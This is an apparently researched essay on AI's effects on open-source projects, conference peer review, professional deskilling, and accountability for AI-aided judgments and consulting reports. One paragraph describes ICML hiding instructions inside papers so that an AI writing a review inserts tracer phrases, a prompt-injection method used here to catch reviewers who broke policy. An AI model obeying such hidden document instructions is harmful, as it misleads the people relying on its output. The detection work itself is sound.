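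Limits on how many pull requests a person can have open are rarer but promising. cURL reduced its limit to two in October, after Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026* noted a steep rise in AI-assisted changes from people who didn't always seem to understand them. A beginner rarely needs more than two at once, so the limit mostly restrains people who send many, but it doesn't help when a large number of people send one each.

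A few projects directly protect beginners' opportunity to learn. LLVM, which makes tools for building programming languages, bans the use of AI on its "good first issues" because they exist to teach newcomers the code. The ban saves maintainers time only if people obey it.

Projects tend to prefer the measures that take the least effort. When Afroz and colleagues asked 229 open-source practitioners which measures they would probably adopt, 73% chose stricter automated tests and 71% chose closing suspicious submissions without review. Checking that contributors understood their work was also popular, at 67%, but only 34% would recruit more people to sort submissions. Afroz and colleagues warn that although quick rejection saves time now, it falls hardest on the rough first attempts that good first issues were meant to encourage. The project may look stable for years before it runs short of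 maintainers.

### Does AI also bring people in?

AI can help a newcomer understand unfamiliar code or write in a second language. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, a 2026 economics paper, cites an estimate that adopting AI is associated with a 3.6% rise in developers' quarterly code contributions. But it also warns that some maintainers may lose a cross-subsidy, the benefit they get from direct contact with their users, when people let an AI system use the software for them.

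*From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) gives more direct evidence on participation. After projects adopted AI, the average share of contributors who were active rose from 78.9% to 86.8%. But the median was 100% before and after, and the rise did not appear consistently in other groups of projects. Developers in its survey generally thought AI helped them contribute, but finding it easier to contribute doesn't necessarily make someone more likely to stay.

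The evidence that AI helps maintainers is stronger. In *Mythos Finds a Curl Vulnerability* (2026), Stenberg credits AI tools with prompting between 200 and 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months. cURL also has AI review pull requests alongside human reviewers, and he thinks the code would be worse without it. One Summer of Code mentor said AI summaries and transcripts made the workload manageable. Another found that AI caught errors in form but missed mistakes that took knowledge of the subject to notice.

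These savings don't always outweigh the extra work. Li and colleagues run an annual event in which newcomers fix problems in quantum-computing software. In 2023, none of the eight maintainers who answered their survey reported more work than expected. In 2026, five of ten did, although six of the ten used AI themselves. Some had spent time explaining why they had rejected poor submissions. The samples are tiny, but they suggest that AI can help maintainers with their own programming while also giving them more work as reviewers.

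### Projects that no longer want outside code

If AI helps maintainers enough, they may stop needing other people's code. *Open Source Stewardship Communities* (Robles and German, 2026) describes projects whose maintainers use AI heavily but restrict code from outsiders, even if a person wrote all of it. Ladybird, a web browser, no longer accepts public pull requests. OpenAI's coding tool Codex accepts them by invitation only. Swamp and Symfony Language Tools ask outsiders to describe problems, which the maintainers then solve with AI. GitHub made such policies easier in 2026 by letting projects switch off pull requests or limit them to chosen people.

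This is a sensible use of the maintainers' time. A clear description of a problem may be all they need from an outsider, and reviewing a stranger's solution can take longer than writing their own. Users can still report bugs, test the software and discuss its direction. But someone who wants a feature the maintainers don't care about can no longer make it more likely to be added by building it themselves.

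The main risk is that no one will be ready to take over when a maintainer leaves. A single maintainer with good AI tools can keep a large project running, so the problem stays hidden until that person leaves. According to a survey cited by Li and colleagues, 81.7% of public quantum computing projects already depend on one contributor for maintenance. Robles and German argue that closed projects need to train successors deliberately, because successors no longer emerge as a by-product of how the projects run. They don't want projects to reopen to everyone, since that would bring back the overload.

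Ghostty, a program for typing commands to a computer, still accepts code from newcomers, but only after a maintainer has vouched for them. They don't need approval again for each later change. This spares maintainers from reviewing code from complete strangers and still lets some newcomers become contributors. Robles and German worry that maintainers may vouch mainly for people like themselves.

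## Who checks the work when output grows faster than reviewers?

The cURL maintainers can be overwhelmed even when most of the security reports they receive are accurate, because somebody has to check each one. Scientific conferences and journals have a similar problem because they rely on volunteer researchers to review papers, which AI has made much quicker to write.

### The cost of producing and the cost of checking

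*Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu, models an economy in which the main limit on what people gain from AI is their capacity to check its work. Every task has a cost to automate, which falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. It also has a cost to verify, which depends on people:

cost to verify = w · t / S

Here w is the checker's wage, t is how long the truth about a result takes to emerge, and S is the checker's experience. A programmer finds out almost instantly whether code compiles, while an investor may wait years to learn whether he backed the right company. Experience reduces the cost of checking because an expert can often foresee how something will turn out, but experts also charge more. If a beginner on $50 an hour needs four hours to check a report, the check costs $200. An expert on $300 an hour who needs only one hour finishes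 sooner, but the check costs $300.

A firm automates a task when AI is cheaper than a person, and has the result checked only if the check fits its budget. The *measurability gap* is the share of tasks that AI can do affordably minus the share that people can check affordably. Suppose AI can affordably do 80 tasks out of 100 and people can affordably check 50. The gap is 30 tasks, but more work than that may go unchecked. If 10 of the 50 checkable tasks are ones AI can't do, people can check only 40 of AI's 80 tasks, which leaves 40 unchecked.

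Unchecked work can look productive because firms often measure something slightly different from what they want. For example, code might pass every test but contain a security hole the tests didn't cover. The firm counts the finished code immediately, while the damage comes later and may fall on somebody else. Catalini and colleagues call this apparent benefit "counterfeit utility". A firm that expects to bear only part of the damage may find it cheaper to skip the check.

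In the model, automation also reduces the later supply of checkers. Experience grows through study and practice, and fades over time:

yearly change in S = δ · study^γ · (work + σ · simulation)^(1−γ) − d · S

The constant δ is how fast people learn, γ is how much theory matters, σ is how realistic simulated practice is, and d is how fast experience fades. Because the formula multiplies study by practice, a person who never practises gains no experience, however long she studies. If AI did all the junior work and nobody provided simulations, existing expertise would fade and no new expertise would replace it. At an invented rate of 5% a year, half of it would disappear in about 14 years.

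Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop". The result depends heavily on the multiplication, which is probably too strict because people usually learn something from study alone. Evidence is also mixed on whether firms are hiring fewer juniors because of AI.

The assumption that checking stays laborious matters even more, and it is false for some tasks. Finding the prime factors of a large number can take months of computing, while checking the answer takes one multiplication. Catalini and colleagues accept that AI can make other checks easy too, but expect many of them to be unreliable. If similar models do the work and check it, both may miss the same mistakes. Murray reports in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify* that Catalini thinks this creates false confidence. Catalini and colleagues' model includes a large penalty for these shared errors,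 but the size of the penalty is an assumption. It should be small if the checker works very differently from the system that produced the work.

### What happened to peer review

Machine learning researchers publish much of their important work at conferences. One of the leading ones, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), reviewed 18,791 papers for its 2026 meeting and 40,458 for 2027, according to *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026). Submissions to ICML, another AI conference, grew almost as fast, from 12,107 in 2025 to 24,371 in 2026, according to *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026). Growth has been slower in software engineering, where submissions to the main conference, ICSE, rose from 1,150 to 1,469 in a year, according to *The Competence Crisis* (Wessel, Feitosa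 and Kochanthara, 2026).

Arbuzov and colleagues used ICLR's public ratings to estimate how much a review reveals about a paper. They compared how much reviewers of the same paper disagree with how much papers differ from one another. The first divided by the second is the *noise*, N, and the correlation between two reviews of the same paper is:

correlation = 1 / (1 + N)

The noise rose from 2.73 in 2023 to 4.21 in 2027, so the correlation fell from 0.27 to 0.19. Arbuzov and colleagues then simulated a conference that accepts the 32% of papers with the highest average ratings. In the table, a paper "belongs" if it would be in the top 32% after a very large number of independent reviews. If the conference accepted papers at random, 32% of the accepted papers would belong.

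| Conference | Papers reviewed | Accepted papers that belong | Papers in the top tenth that are rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,833 | 67.5% | 13% |
| 2025 | 11,423 | 64.8% | 16% |
| 2026 | 18,791 | 63.9% | 17% |
| 2027 | 40,458 | 58.5% | 25% |

The decline up to 2025 seems to have happened because ratings of different papers moved closer together. The share of ratings that meant a clear accept fell from 12.0% in 2023 to 7.8% in 2025, and by then six in ten were just above or just below the acceptance threshold. Either fewer papers stood out or reviewers had become reluctant to give high marks. Careless reviewing doesn't seem to explain the decline, because reviewers of the same paper disagreed about as much as before.

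The sharp fall in 2027 came mostly from changes in how the conference reviewed papers. Each paper had about 3.1 reviews instead of 3.9, and reviewers chose from four ratings instead of six. In the simulation, these two changes account for 4.7 of the 5.4 percentage points lost that year. Reviews per paper fell even though reviewers did far more work in total, as the overload mechanism predicts.

Adding reviews would take a lot of reviewers' time and wouldn't help much. Assuming three hours per review, the first round for 2027 took 188 working years. Going back to 3.9 reviews per paper would take about 50 more, but the share of accepted papers that belong would rise only from 58.5% to 60.8%.

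These figures come from a model in which reviewers' shared opinion counts as the truth, so it can't detect a mistake they would all make. Arbuzov and colleagues are also promoting an alternative, in which software would screen the papers, twenty people would judge a short summary of each one that passed, and only the leading papers would get full reviews. They estimate that this would take 87 working years.

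Arbuzov and colleagues also show why agreement among reviewers is a poor measure of quality. After authors replied to the reviews in 2025, the correlation between reviewers' ratings rose from 0.15 to 0.33. But when the researchers simulated similar changes in ratings without giving reviewers any new information, the share of selected papers that deserved selection fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. Real replies contain new information, so discussion may still improve decisions, but a conference can't tell whether it does by measuring how closely reviewers agree.

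### How much of the writing is AI's?

Nobody has shown how much of the growth in submissions AI caused. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (2026) warns that counts of papers and reviews can't establish this, and ICLR notes that much of the growth in machine-learning research came before AI could do a substantial part of the work. But the amount of AI-written text has clearly risen.

NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, ran an AI-text detector called Pangram on its papers. Among position papers, which argue for a point of view, the share with at least half their passages flagged as AI-written rose from 28.5% in 2025 to 70.5% in 2026. Among papers on datasets and evaluation, it rose from 5.6% to 43.7%. The detector flagged none of 159 papers that another conference accepted in 2022, before ChatGPT appeared.

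The figures depend on the method. When the organisers divided the position papers into shorter passages, the share of papers with at least 90% of their passages flagged fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. They rejected 178 position papers, 18.4% of the total, for breaking a rule that people must write most of the text. They argued that AI-written text shifts the work of checking onto reviewers, who can't tell whether the author has verified it.

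An author can add an invented reference in seconds without noticing, but checking for it can take much more effort. The Next Web describes an analysis in which one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in early 2026. ICLR (2026) explains that software flagged suspicious references but raised many false alarms, so at least three people looked at every flagged paper before the conference rejected any.

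Reviewers use AI too. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that Pangram classified 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated, while only 9% of the papers had more than half AI text. Reviewers there seem to have let AI write the whole text more often than authors did. Pangram's makers sell AI detection, but the conference was worried enough to run two detectors of its own. It told area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee reviewers, which reviews both detectors had flagged, and left them to judge the quality.

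ICML tested reviewers' honesty more directly. It let them choose between a policy that allowed some use of AI and one that banned it, and nobody who strongly preferred the first was assigned to the second. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers then hid an instruction in each paper that people wouldn't see but an AI system would read, telling it to include two phrases in its review, drawn at random from a list of 170,000. The organisers found that 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, had been written using AI by people who had agreed not to use it, and they rejected 497 papers submitted by these reviewers. The true number of violations was probably higher, because a reviewer could escape detection by rewriting the AI's text.

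### Limits on papers and compulsory reviewing

Many conferences now make authors review as well as submit. In principle, the number of reviewers then grows in proportion to the number of papers. If each paper needs three reviews and supplies one reviewer, each reviewer gets three papers however large the conference becomes. For 2027, AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, requires each submission's authors to nominate one of themselves to review. ICML required authors with four or more submissions to review in 2026 unless they had an exemption.

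But the rule can't ensure that the extra reviewers are competent or willing. At ICLR 2026, about 20% of submissions had no author among the conference's reviewers. The ICML papers rejected after the hidden-instruction test belonged to people reviewing under such a rule, which suggests that some compulsory reviewers will do as little as they can.

ICLR therefore also limited submissions for 2027. No author could appear on more than 20 papers, or on more than one paper that had no qualified reviewer among its authors. If authors exceeded a limit, ICLR would reject their excess papers at random. The organisers had some evidence for the stricter limit on newcomers. Of the 2026 papers with no qualified reviewer among their authors, the conference rejected a quarter before review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of other papers. Some of these papers were excellent, though, and the organisers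 admit that the rule gives newcomers a reason to offer experienced researchers credit for work they didn't do.

The number of reviewed papers more than doubled despite the limits. It might have risen further without them, but the 20-paper cap could not have had much effect, since fewer than 0.2% of authors had exceeded it the year before.

The website arXiv, where researchers post papers, usually before peer review, relies on volunteers to screen submissions and has had a similar experience. It received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, nearly double the number two years earlier, and these generated almost 9,000 support requests (Boboris, 2026, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*). On October 1 arXiv limited each author to two new submissions a month, as a stopgap while it improves its procedures. That month it received a record 42,152 (Times Higher Education, 2026, *Submissions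 to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*), though October is a day longer than September, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%. One month is too short to judge the limit, but like cURL's cap on open pull requests, it does little when many people send one or two each.

The biologist Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv now limits how much science enters the record to what its volunteer moderators have time to review. A researcher with good AI tools might have more than two worthwhile results in a month. A limit treats her the same as someone who submits junk, because arXiv doesn't have time to tell them apart.

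Penalties for carelessness are better targeted. arXiv can ban authors for a year if a paper shows that they didn't check an AI system's output, for example by still containing a chatbot's question to the user. But Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* reports doubts that the ban can be enforced, and authors who cheat carefully would remove such traces.

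### Can people check work they no longer do?

People also learn to judge research by reviewing it. A doctoral student who reviews a paper has to decide whether its evidence supports its claims, and she can then compare her opinion with those of more experienced reviewers. If she asks AI to write the review, she loses much of that practice.

For *Beyond Detection*, Chakravorti, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people who had helped run AI and human–computer interaction conferences. All 14 said peer review was already under strain before generative AI. One described committee members with 8 to 15 reviews to do for a single conference. Another said that experienced reviewers were becoming hard to find, that early-career replacements could produce weaker reviews, and that senior reviewers now also had to check whether other people's reviews were AI-generated. This checking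 takes time away from teaching, as it does in Google Summer of Code.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) note in *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* that reviewers already receive little formal training and rarely get structured feedback. In the survey that Wessel and colleagues analysed, established software engineering researchers named mentoring as a main source of joy, but feared that the people they mentored would lose deep skills by relying on AI.

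Experienced people could also lose skills, which is called *deskilling*. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Some AI systems mark suspicious areas on the screen during the examination. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using such a system in late 2021. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the system was introduced.

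| Examinations | Number | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience doesn't explain the fall. They may have come to rely on the system to direct their attention. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, and the patients may have differed between the two periods. The total number of examinations also rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. The last row of the table shows that even with AI, doctors found adenomas less often than they had before AI was introduced, which suggests that something besides lost skill had changed.

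Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. A temporary change in habits seems at least as likely, and might reverse if doctors regularly worked without the system. Either would be a problem for a hospital that expects its doctors to notice what the AI misses.

Companies pay auditors to check their accounts and give an opinion on whether the accounts are fair. Auditors are supposed to exercise *professional scepticism*, which means keeping a questioning mind and assessing evidence critically. Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, lists automation bias as one of the threats to this scepticism in its standard on managing audit quality. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a system's output even when there is reason to doubt it.

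In 2025 the council reviewed how six large audit firms approve automated tools, including AI. The firms had procedures for testing tools before use, but didn't formally measure how the tools affected audit quality. So a firm could know that a tool worked as designed but not whether its auditors were catching more or fewer errors.

The council's standards also require experienced staff to direct and review the work of less experienced colleagues. Juniors have traditionally started with simple tests, such as comparing invoices with entries in the accounts. Software can compare every invoice instead of a sample, which should catch more mismatches. But a junior who never handles invoices may find it harder to recognise a fake one that matches the accounts.

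### Letting machines check

AI can also do some of the checking. In a trial for its 2026 meeting, AAAI, a major AI conference, gave each of the 22,977 papers in full review one clearly labelled AI review alongside the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that examined each paper in five stages, could run code and search the literature, and criticised its own draft before finishing. It produced all the reviews in less than a day at a cost of under $1 per paper, which suggests that verification need not stay expensive.

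The organisers asked authors and reviewers to rate both kinds of review on a five-point scale. AI reviews scored higher on six of nine criteria. Their largest lead, 0.67 points, was in finding technical errors. But respondents thought AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor problems and to contain technical errors themselves. Taking part was voluntary, and people's opinions of a review can't show whether its criticisms were correct.

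Among reviewers and the people overseeing them, 46.6% agreed that the AI had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. So people and AI seem to make different mistakes, which is a good reason to use both. The trial didn't test Catalini's main worry, that AI will miss mistakes made by other AI systems.

It also didn't save reviewers any work, because the AI reviews didn't replace any human ones. Only 13.8% of these respondents said the AI review had changed their assessment of the paper. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which ChatGPT made it easier for reviewers to put their judgements into words but didn't save them time overall, because they had to check what it wrote.

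ICLR tried a more limited approach in 2025, when an AI system commented on reviews that people had already written. If a reviewer wrote that a paper didn't suit the conference, the system might suggest explaining why. In a randomised trial covering more than 20,000 reviews, 27% of the reviewers who received comments revised their reviews, according to *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026). Chen and colleagues found that reviewers welcomed help with clarity but resisted comments that challenged their judgement. Newcomers could learn something from this kind of tool, since they still have to form their own opinion first.

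Formal proof largely avoids the problem of shared blind spots. The checker is a conventional program rather than a language model, and it accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results. A persuasive but faulty argument fails, whether a person or an AI wrote it. The checker could have a bug, but its core is small enough for experts to inspect, and they can run the proof through a second checker. A computer can often check in minutes a proof that would take a human referee months, so the measurability gap may nearly close here.

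People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended. The twin prime conjecture, for example, states that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by 2. Suppose someone writes it for the computer as "For every number n, there are two different primes p and q, both larger than n, such that q − p is at most 2." This looks reasonable, but the writer forgot to require that q is the larger prime. If p is 101 and q is 11, q − p is −90, which satisfies the condition. The statement now follows easily from Euclid's result that there are infinitely many primes. The computer would correctly accept a short proof of it, and a careless reader might announce that the conjecture had been settled.

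Reading a statement is usually much less work than reading its proof, but the reader must know both the subject and the conventions of the formal language. In Lean, for instance, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers. When AI writes the statement as well as the proof, reading the statement becomes the main human check.

A formal proof also can't establish that a result matters. A computer will certify a trivial fact about whole numbers as readily as a major theorem. ICLR similarly distinguishes the correctness of a paper's claims, which is mostly objective, from their significance, which depends on a research community's taste.

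In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) proposes dividing all peer review between people and AI. Authors would submit a 1,500-word case for their work, which people would judge, and an appendix of any length, which AI would check by rerunning the code and recalculating the statistics. Reviewers would read far less, and rerunning an analysis tests it better than skimming a description of it. Kostakos leaves open who would audit the AI checkers. Most sciences also depend on facts that no appendix can prove. For example, software can recalculate every average in a medical trial without detecting that someone invented the patients.

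## Who explains and answers for a result that a machine produced?

Checking can show whether a result is right. The people affected by the result may also want to know why they should accept it and who will answer for it if it is wrong. AI makes it easy to produce something that looks like public justification but meets neither need.

### Explanation, justification and accountability

An *explanation* describes how an output arose. A *justification* gives good reasons for accepting it. *Accountability* means that someone can be questioned about the output and face a penalty if they did wrong.

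Suppose an AI system writes the structural report for an old parking garage and recommends that the owner strengthen four columns. An explanation might be that photographs of cracks influenced the system's answer most. A justification would be that those columns carry more load than the design standard allows. If a licensed engineer signed the report, she is accountable for it, because an inquiry can question her and a regulator can take away her licence.

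An explanation of how a result was produced, a good reason to accept it, and a person who is accountable for it can each exist without the others. If the system copied the number four from a report on a similar garage, that explains the recommendation but is no reason to follow it. A correct load calculation is a good reason even if nobody knows how the system arrived at it. An engineer who signs the recommendation without reading it can lose her licence, but she can't defend it.

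A fluent report can hide bad reasons and the fact that nobody has to answer for them. The AI's version might have thirty pages of calculations, cite the right standard and reach a confident conclusion. It would look like a full justification to the owner even if the system had assumed the wrong thickness of concrete and its supplier accepted no liability. A report like that used to be some evidence that an engineer had thought about the garage.

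### What judges' reasons are for

Judges have a more explicit duty to give reasons than most professionals. The European Court of Human Rights treats this duty as part of the right to a fair trial. Judges must at least answer the arguments that could decide the case, though not every argument the parties raise.

In a hypothetical case, a judge lets a landlord evict a tenant who says she paid her rent in cash. The tenant learns from the judge's reasons that the court considered her argument and why it failed. Her lawyer can see whether the judge applied the wrong rule about proof, which might be grounds for an appeal. Other tenants learn that they should ask for receipts.

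Writing the reasons also makes the judge check them. She may start to write that the landlord's bank records contradict the tenant, then look at the records again and find that they cover the wrong months. American judges say that such a decision "won't write".

AI could serve the tenant, her lawyer and future tenants reasonably well if what it writes is accurate. The discipline that writing imposes on the judge is easier to lose. If she asks an AI system to support her conclusion, it will usually produce an argument for it, so she may never notice the problem with the dates. Asking it instead for the best arguments against her conclusion might catch more mistakes than writing alone, but she would have to want to find them.

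In a June speech to Canadian judges, Kyrou (2026), a judge who heads Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal, warned that judges who use AI may lose skills they spent years developing. He thought the risk was greater for young lawyers and new judges, who might come to depend on AI before their skills had matured.

### Should judges who use AI have to explain more?

European law requires little extra explanation from a judge who uses AI. The EU's data protection law is generally thought to give people a right to an explanation when software alone makes a decision about them, but a judge who uses AI still makes the final decision. The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk systems, including some used in courts, but suppliers have some freedom to decide that their own system isn't high-risk. The Act's rule on disclosing AI-written text exempts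 text that a person has reviewed and takes editorial responsibility for, which probably covers most judgments.

One proposal in legal scholarship would make judges' duty to give reasons stricter. A judge would have to disclose which AI system she used, at what stage and why, what she asked it, how she checked the output and whether it changed her mind. She would also have to describe in general terms how the system works. The proposal is meant to make judges examine AI's output more carefully and to let the parties challenge it.

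Most of this is explanation rather than justification. The evicted tenant might learn which system summarised the bank records and still not understand why the judge disbelieved her. But the information could help her lawyer find a mistake, because he would know to compare the summary with the records.

The case for a stricter duty comes with some serious drawbacks, which its proponent acknowledges:

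- Few judges could explain how a language model works, and the technical methods for explaining a model's output only approximate what it did.
- Judgments would become longer, and readers might miss the important parts.
- In Brazil and Mexico, where judges must already give fuller reasons, parties often appeal just because they disagree with the reasoning.
- Judges might end up answering for faults in systems that private companies built.
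- The extra work could use up the time that AI had saved.

It also might not make judges more careful. People facing a complex task sometimes accept an AI system's answer because working through its explanation takes too much effort. The proposal's proponent leaves open whether more explanation is the right solution.

A less burdensome alternative is for courts to keep detailed records of how they chose and used an AI system. An appeal judge could then investigate a suspicious decision without every judgment needing a technical appendix. This seems more practical, but it helps only parties who already have some reason to suspect a problem.

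### What the courts' own rules require

Under the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (October 2025), judges in England and Wales are personally responsible for anything produced in their name and must always read the underlying documents. They may use AI to summarise long texts, and generally don't have to describe how they prepared a judgment. The guidance advises against using AI for legal analysis because public chatbots did not produce convincing reasoning.

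Quebec's courts adopted stricter guidelines in 2026. The chief judges of the province's municipal courts, the Court of Québec, the Superior Court and the Court of Appeal signed the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, dated 31 August. Judges must not use generative AI if the purpose or effect is to formulate the reasons for a decision, determine its outcome, assess credibility or interpret disputed facts. They also should not give it draft judgments, even to correct the language. In October 2025, by contrast, the Superior Court was allowing about 20 judges to use AI for research, translation and draft judgments in a pilot project, according to *Quebec Superior Court launches AI pilot project* (Millán, 2025).

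The English objection to AI legal analysis is about quality, so the objection weakens as AI gets better at legal reasoning. Quebec's chief judges also doubt that AI can understand a case, but they add that it bears no responsibility for what it produces, which would be true even if it reasoned perfectly.

The Quebec rule is hard to apply in borderline cases. Judges may use AI for a purely descriptive summary of testimony, but not to select what is relevant. A two-page summary of three days of testimony must leave most of it out, and choosing what to leave out is partly a judgement about relevance. Kyrou sees a similarly fine distinction between edits that make a judgment more readable and edits that change its legal meaning. New South Wales avoids that difficulty by banning generative AI even for editing and proofreading judgments, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial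 officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI*.

The table compares the English and Quebec rules with two others that the Victorian Law Reform Commission describes.

| Rules | Position on AI and judges' reasoning | Must judges disclose that they used AI? |
|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Legal analysis "not recommended" | Not generally |
| Quebec | Must not formulate reasons; may help with descriptive passages | No such requirement |
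| Colombia | Must not replace human decision-making | Yes, including how they used it and which tools |
| UNESCO draft guidelines | May help draft rulings | Yes, with AI-written text in quotation marks |

Quebec's guidelines are also weaker than their wording suggests. They contain the words "must not", but they set no penalty, and the chief judges describe them as recommendations. One question on an attached checklist is whether the judge formed her own analysis before consulting AI. Doing so would help preserve the discipline of writing, but the checklist is optional.

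Very little is known about whether judges follow such rules. If judges don't have to disclose AI use, outsiders will usually discover it only through an obvious mistake. In March 2026 La Presse reported that a Quebec decision had cited cases that didn't exist, according to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026). This raised suspicion that the judge had used AI, and gave the courts a reason to write their guidelines quickly. In June, Kyrou knew of no Australian judge or tribunal member who had been criticised for using AI in decisions. They may all have followed the rules, or some may have broken them without making a mistake that outsiders noticed.

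Some judges may break the rules by accident. The Canadian Judicial Council (2024) warned that judges might be using generative AI without realising it, and ordinary translation or grammar-checking software can now include it. Judges' law clerks may use it too, but only three courts reported having rules for them in Canadian Lawyer's 2026 survey, *How Canada’s courts are regulating, using, and evaluating generative AI*.

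People who appear in court face clearer penalties. In October 2025, Quebec's Superior Court ordered a litigant to pay $5,000 over eight AI-invented quotations (Petit, 2025, *AI in the Courtroom*). If a judge made the same mistake, an appeal court could overturn the decision, but only if someone noticed the mistake and paid for an appeal.

### Deloitte's invented references

Governments often use consultants' reports to justify their decisions. In December 2024 an Australian government department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the system it uses to automate penalties for people on welfare. The report, dated July 2025, cost about A$440,000. According to Region, it cited academic works that didn't exist and included an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment.

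Neither Deloitte nor the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which had commissioned the report, caught these errors before publication. A welfare academic noticed them and contacted a journalist, according to emails the department released. In August the Australian Financial Review asked Deloitte about four of the sources.

In a September letter to the Department of Finance, Deloitte (2025) said that its team had used generative AI just before issuing the report, to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format citations. The team had reviewed the AI's output, corrected some errors and missed others. The team had also used a separate AI tool, with the client's consent, to analyse computer code.

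By this account, AI did not write the report's conclusions, but readers use references to check whether conclusions are supported. These readers needed to know whether the government was treating welfare recipients lawfully, and an invented quotation from a judge could have persuaded them that a court had settled that question.

Deloitte's two letters about its checking are hard to reconcile. In September it said it had carried out a review in line with its policies. In October its Australian chief executive, Joanne Gorton, signed an apology admitting that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025).

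The firm repaid A$97,587, less than a quarter of the fee, according to Finance Department evidence quoted in the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). Senators questioned government officials about the report. Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) reported that by December the government was reviewing whether Deloitte should remain an approved supplier. The firm as a whole was held accountable to some extent, but neither letter names the people who prepared or checked the citations. The public copy of the September letter also omits the name of the partner who signed it.

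The department published a corrected version in October. Karp reported in the Australian Financial Review that it contained new citation errors, and that two academics questioned whether their own work was relevant to the points it was cited to support. They were concerned that Deloitte had merely replaced fake references with real ones. If so, at least some of the references were never the basis for the conclusions.

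Similar errors have since come to light in other Deloitte reports. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, describes a Canadian province's health plan that cited fake studies under the names of real researchers. The report cost C$1.6 million. According to Brake (2026), in *Watchdog says it can’t investigate Deloitte over use of AI*, a watchdog said it had no power to investigate Deloitte, and internal emails showed that the firm had helped the government write its response to a news outlet's investigation of the firm's own work.

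In October 2026, Western Australia also asked for its money back, in this case for a A$166,000 Deloitte study of merging three universities. Deloitte had disclosed in the study that it used AI. Members of the public found fake references in it, and the government at first only told the firm to correct them, according to *Revise and resubmit* (Times Higher Education, 2026). Journalists then found that costs the study gave as A$399 million added up to A$659 million, according to *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026). The government said it had been told that the errors didn't affect the findings.

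In all three cases, outsiders exposed the problem. Fake references are unusually easy to expose, because anyone can search for a book and fail to find it. A bad assumption in a cost estimate can do more harm, and finding it takes someone who understands the subject and has time to look.

### Being able to defend what one signs

Scientists also publish claims that other people have to act on. In a November 2026 open letter, 36 early-career geoscientists call for a "Human Guarantee", under which people critically oversee scientific claims and answer for them whether or not AI helped. Zaccagnino, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) worry in *The Human Guarantee* about a "separation of authorship from responsibility", in which researchers sign papers they don't understand well enough to question or defend.

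In one of their examples, from earthquake research, AI can identify when a seismic wave reached an instrument and attach a high probability to its answer. The earthquake's location may still be very uncertain, because it also depends on where the instruments were and how fast waves travel through the rock. A scientist who understood only the software's output might give a civil protection agency a precise location without realising how wrong it could be.

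In their letter, Zaccagnino and colleagues call for journals to ask authors which AI tools they used for important parts of the work and how they checked the results. They also want oral discussion to complement written work in assessments, from school exams to academic appointments, with some tasks done without AI. To make this possible, they ask institutions to set aside time for peer review and reward good mentoring. They want all researchers to have access to AI, partly because it helps people who don't write easily in English. They also consider explaining the implications of research to be one of scientists' duties to society, and some mathematicians now see joining public debate about AI as a duty too.

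An oral discussion tests whether a person knows the reasons for her conclusions. A signature makes her accountable, much as lawyers answer for work they supervise, but it doesn't show that she knows those reasons. Some open-source maintainers also test this by asking contributors why they wrote a change in a particular way. Oral assessment takes up experts' time, though, and the letter doesn't estimate how much. The letter states what these scientists want, and it's too early to know whether any institution will act on it.

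### Could AI give people better reasons?

Human decision-makers often give poor reasons or none. A bank may refuse a loan with a form letter, and a busy tribunal may dismiss a claim in two sentences. European judges can sometimes meet their duty to give reasons just by endorsing a lower court's reasoning. So for many people, the realistic alternative to AI-written reasons is a form letter rather than a careful judgment.

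AI could write each of these people two clear pages in a language they read well, then answer their questions. Some judicial guidance already allows part of this. eDiscovery Today's *Judicious Judge's Guide* (2026) describes a guide that lists 19 ways judges can use generative AI, including drafting routine orders.

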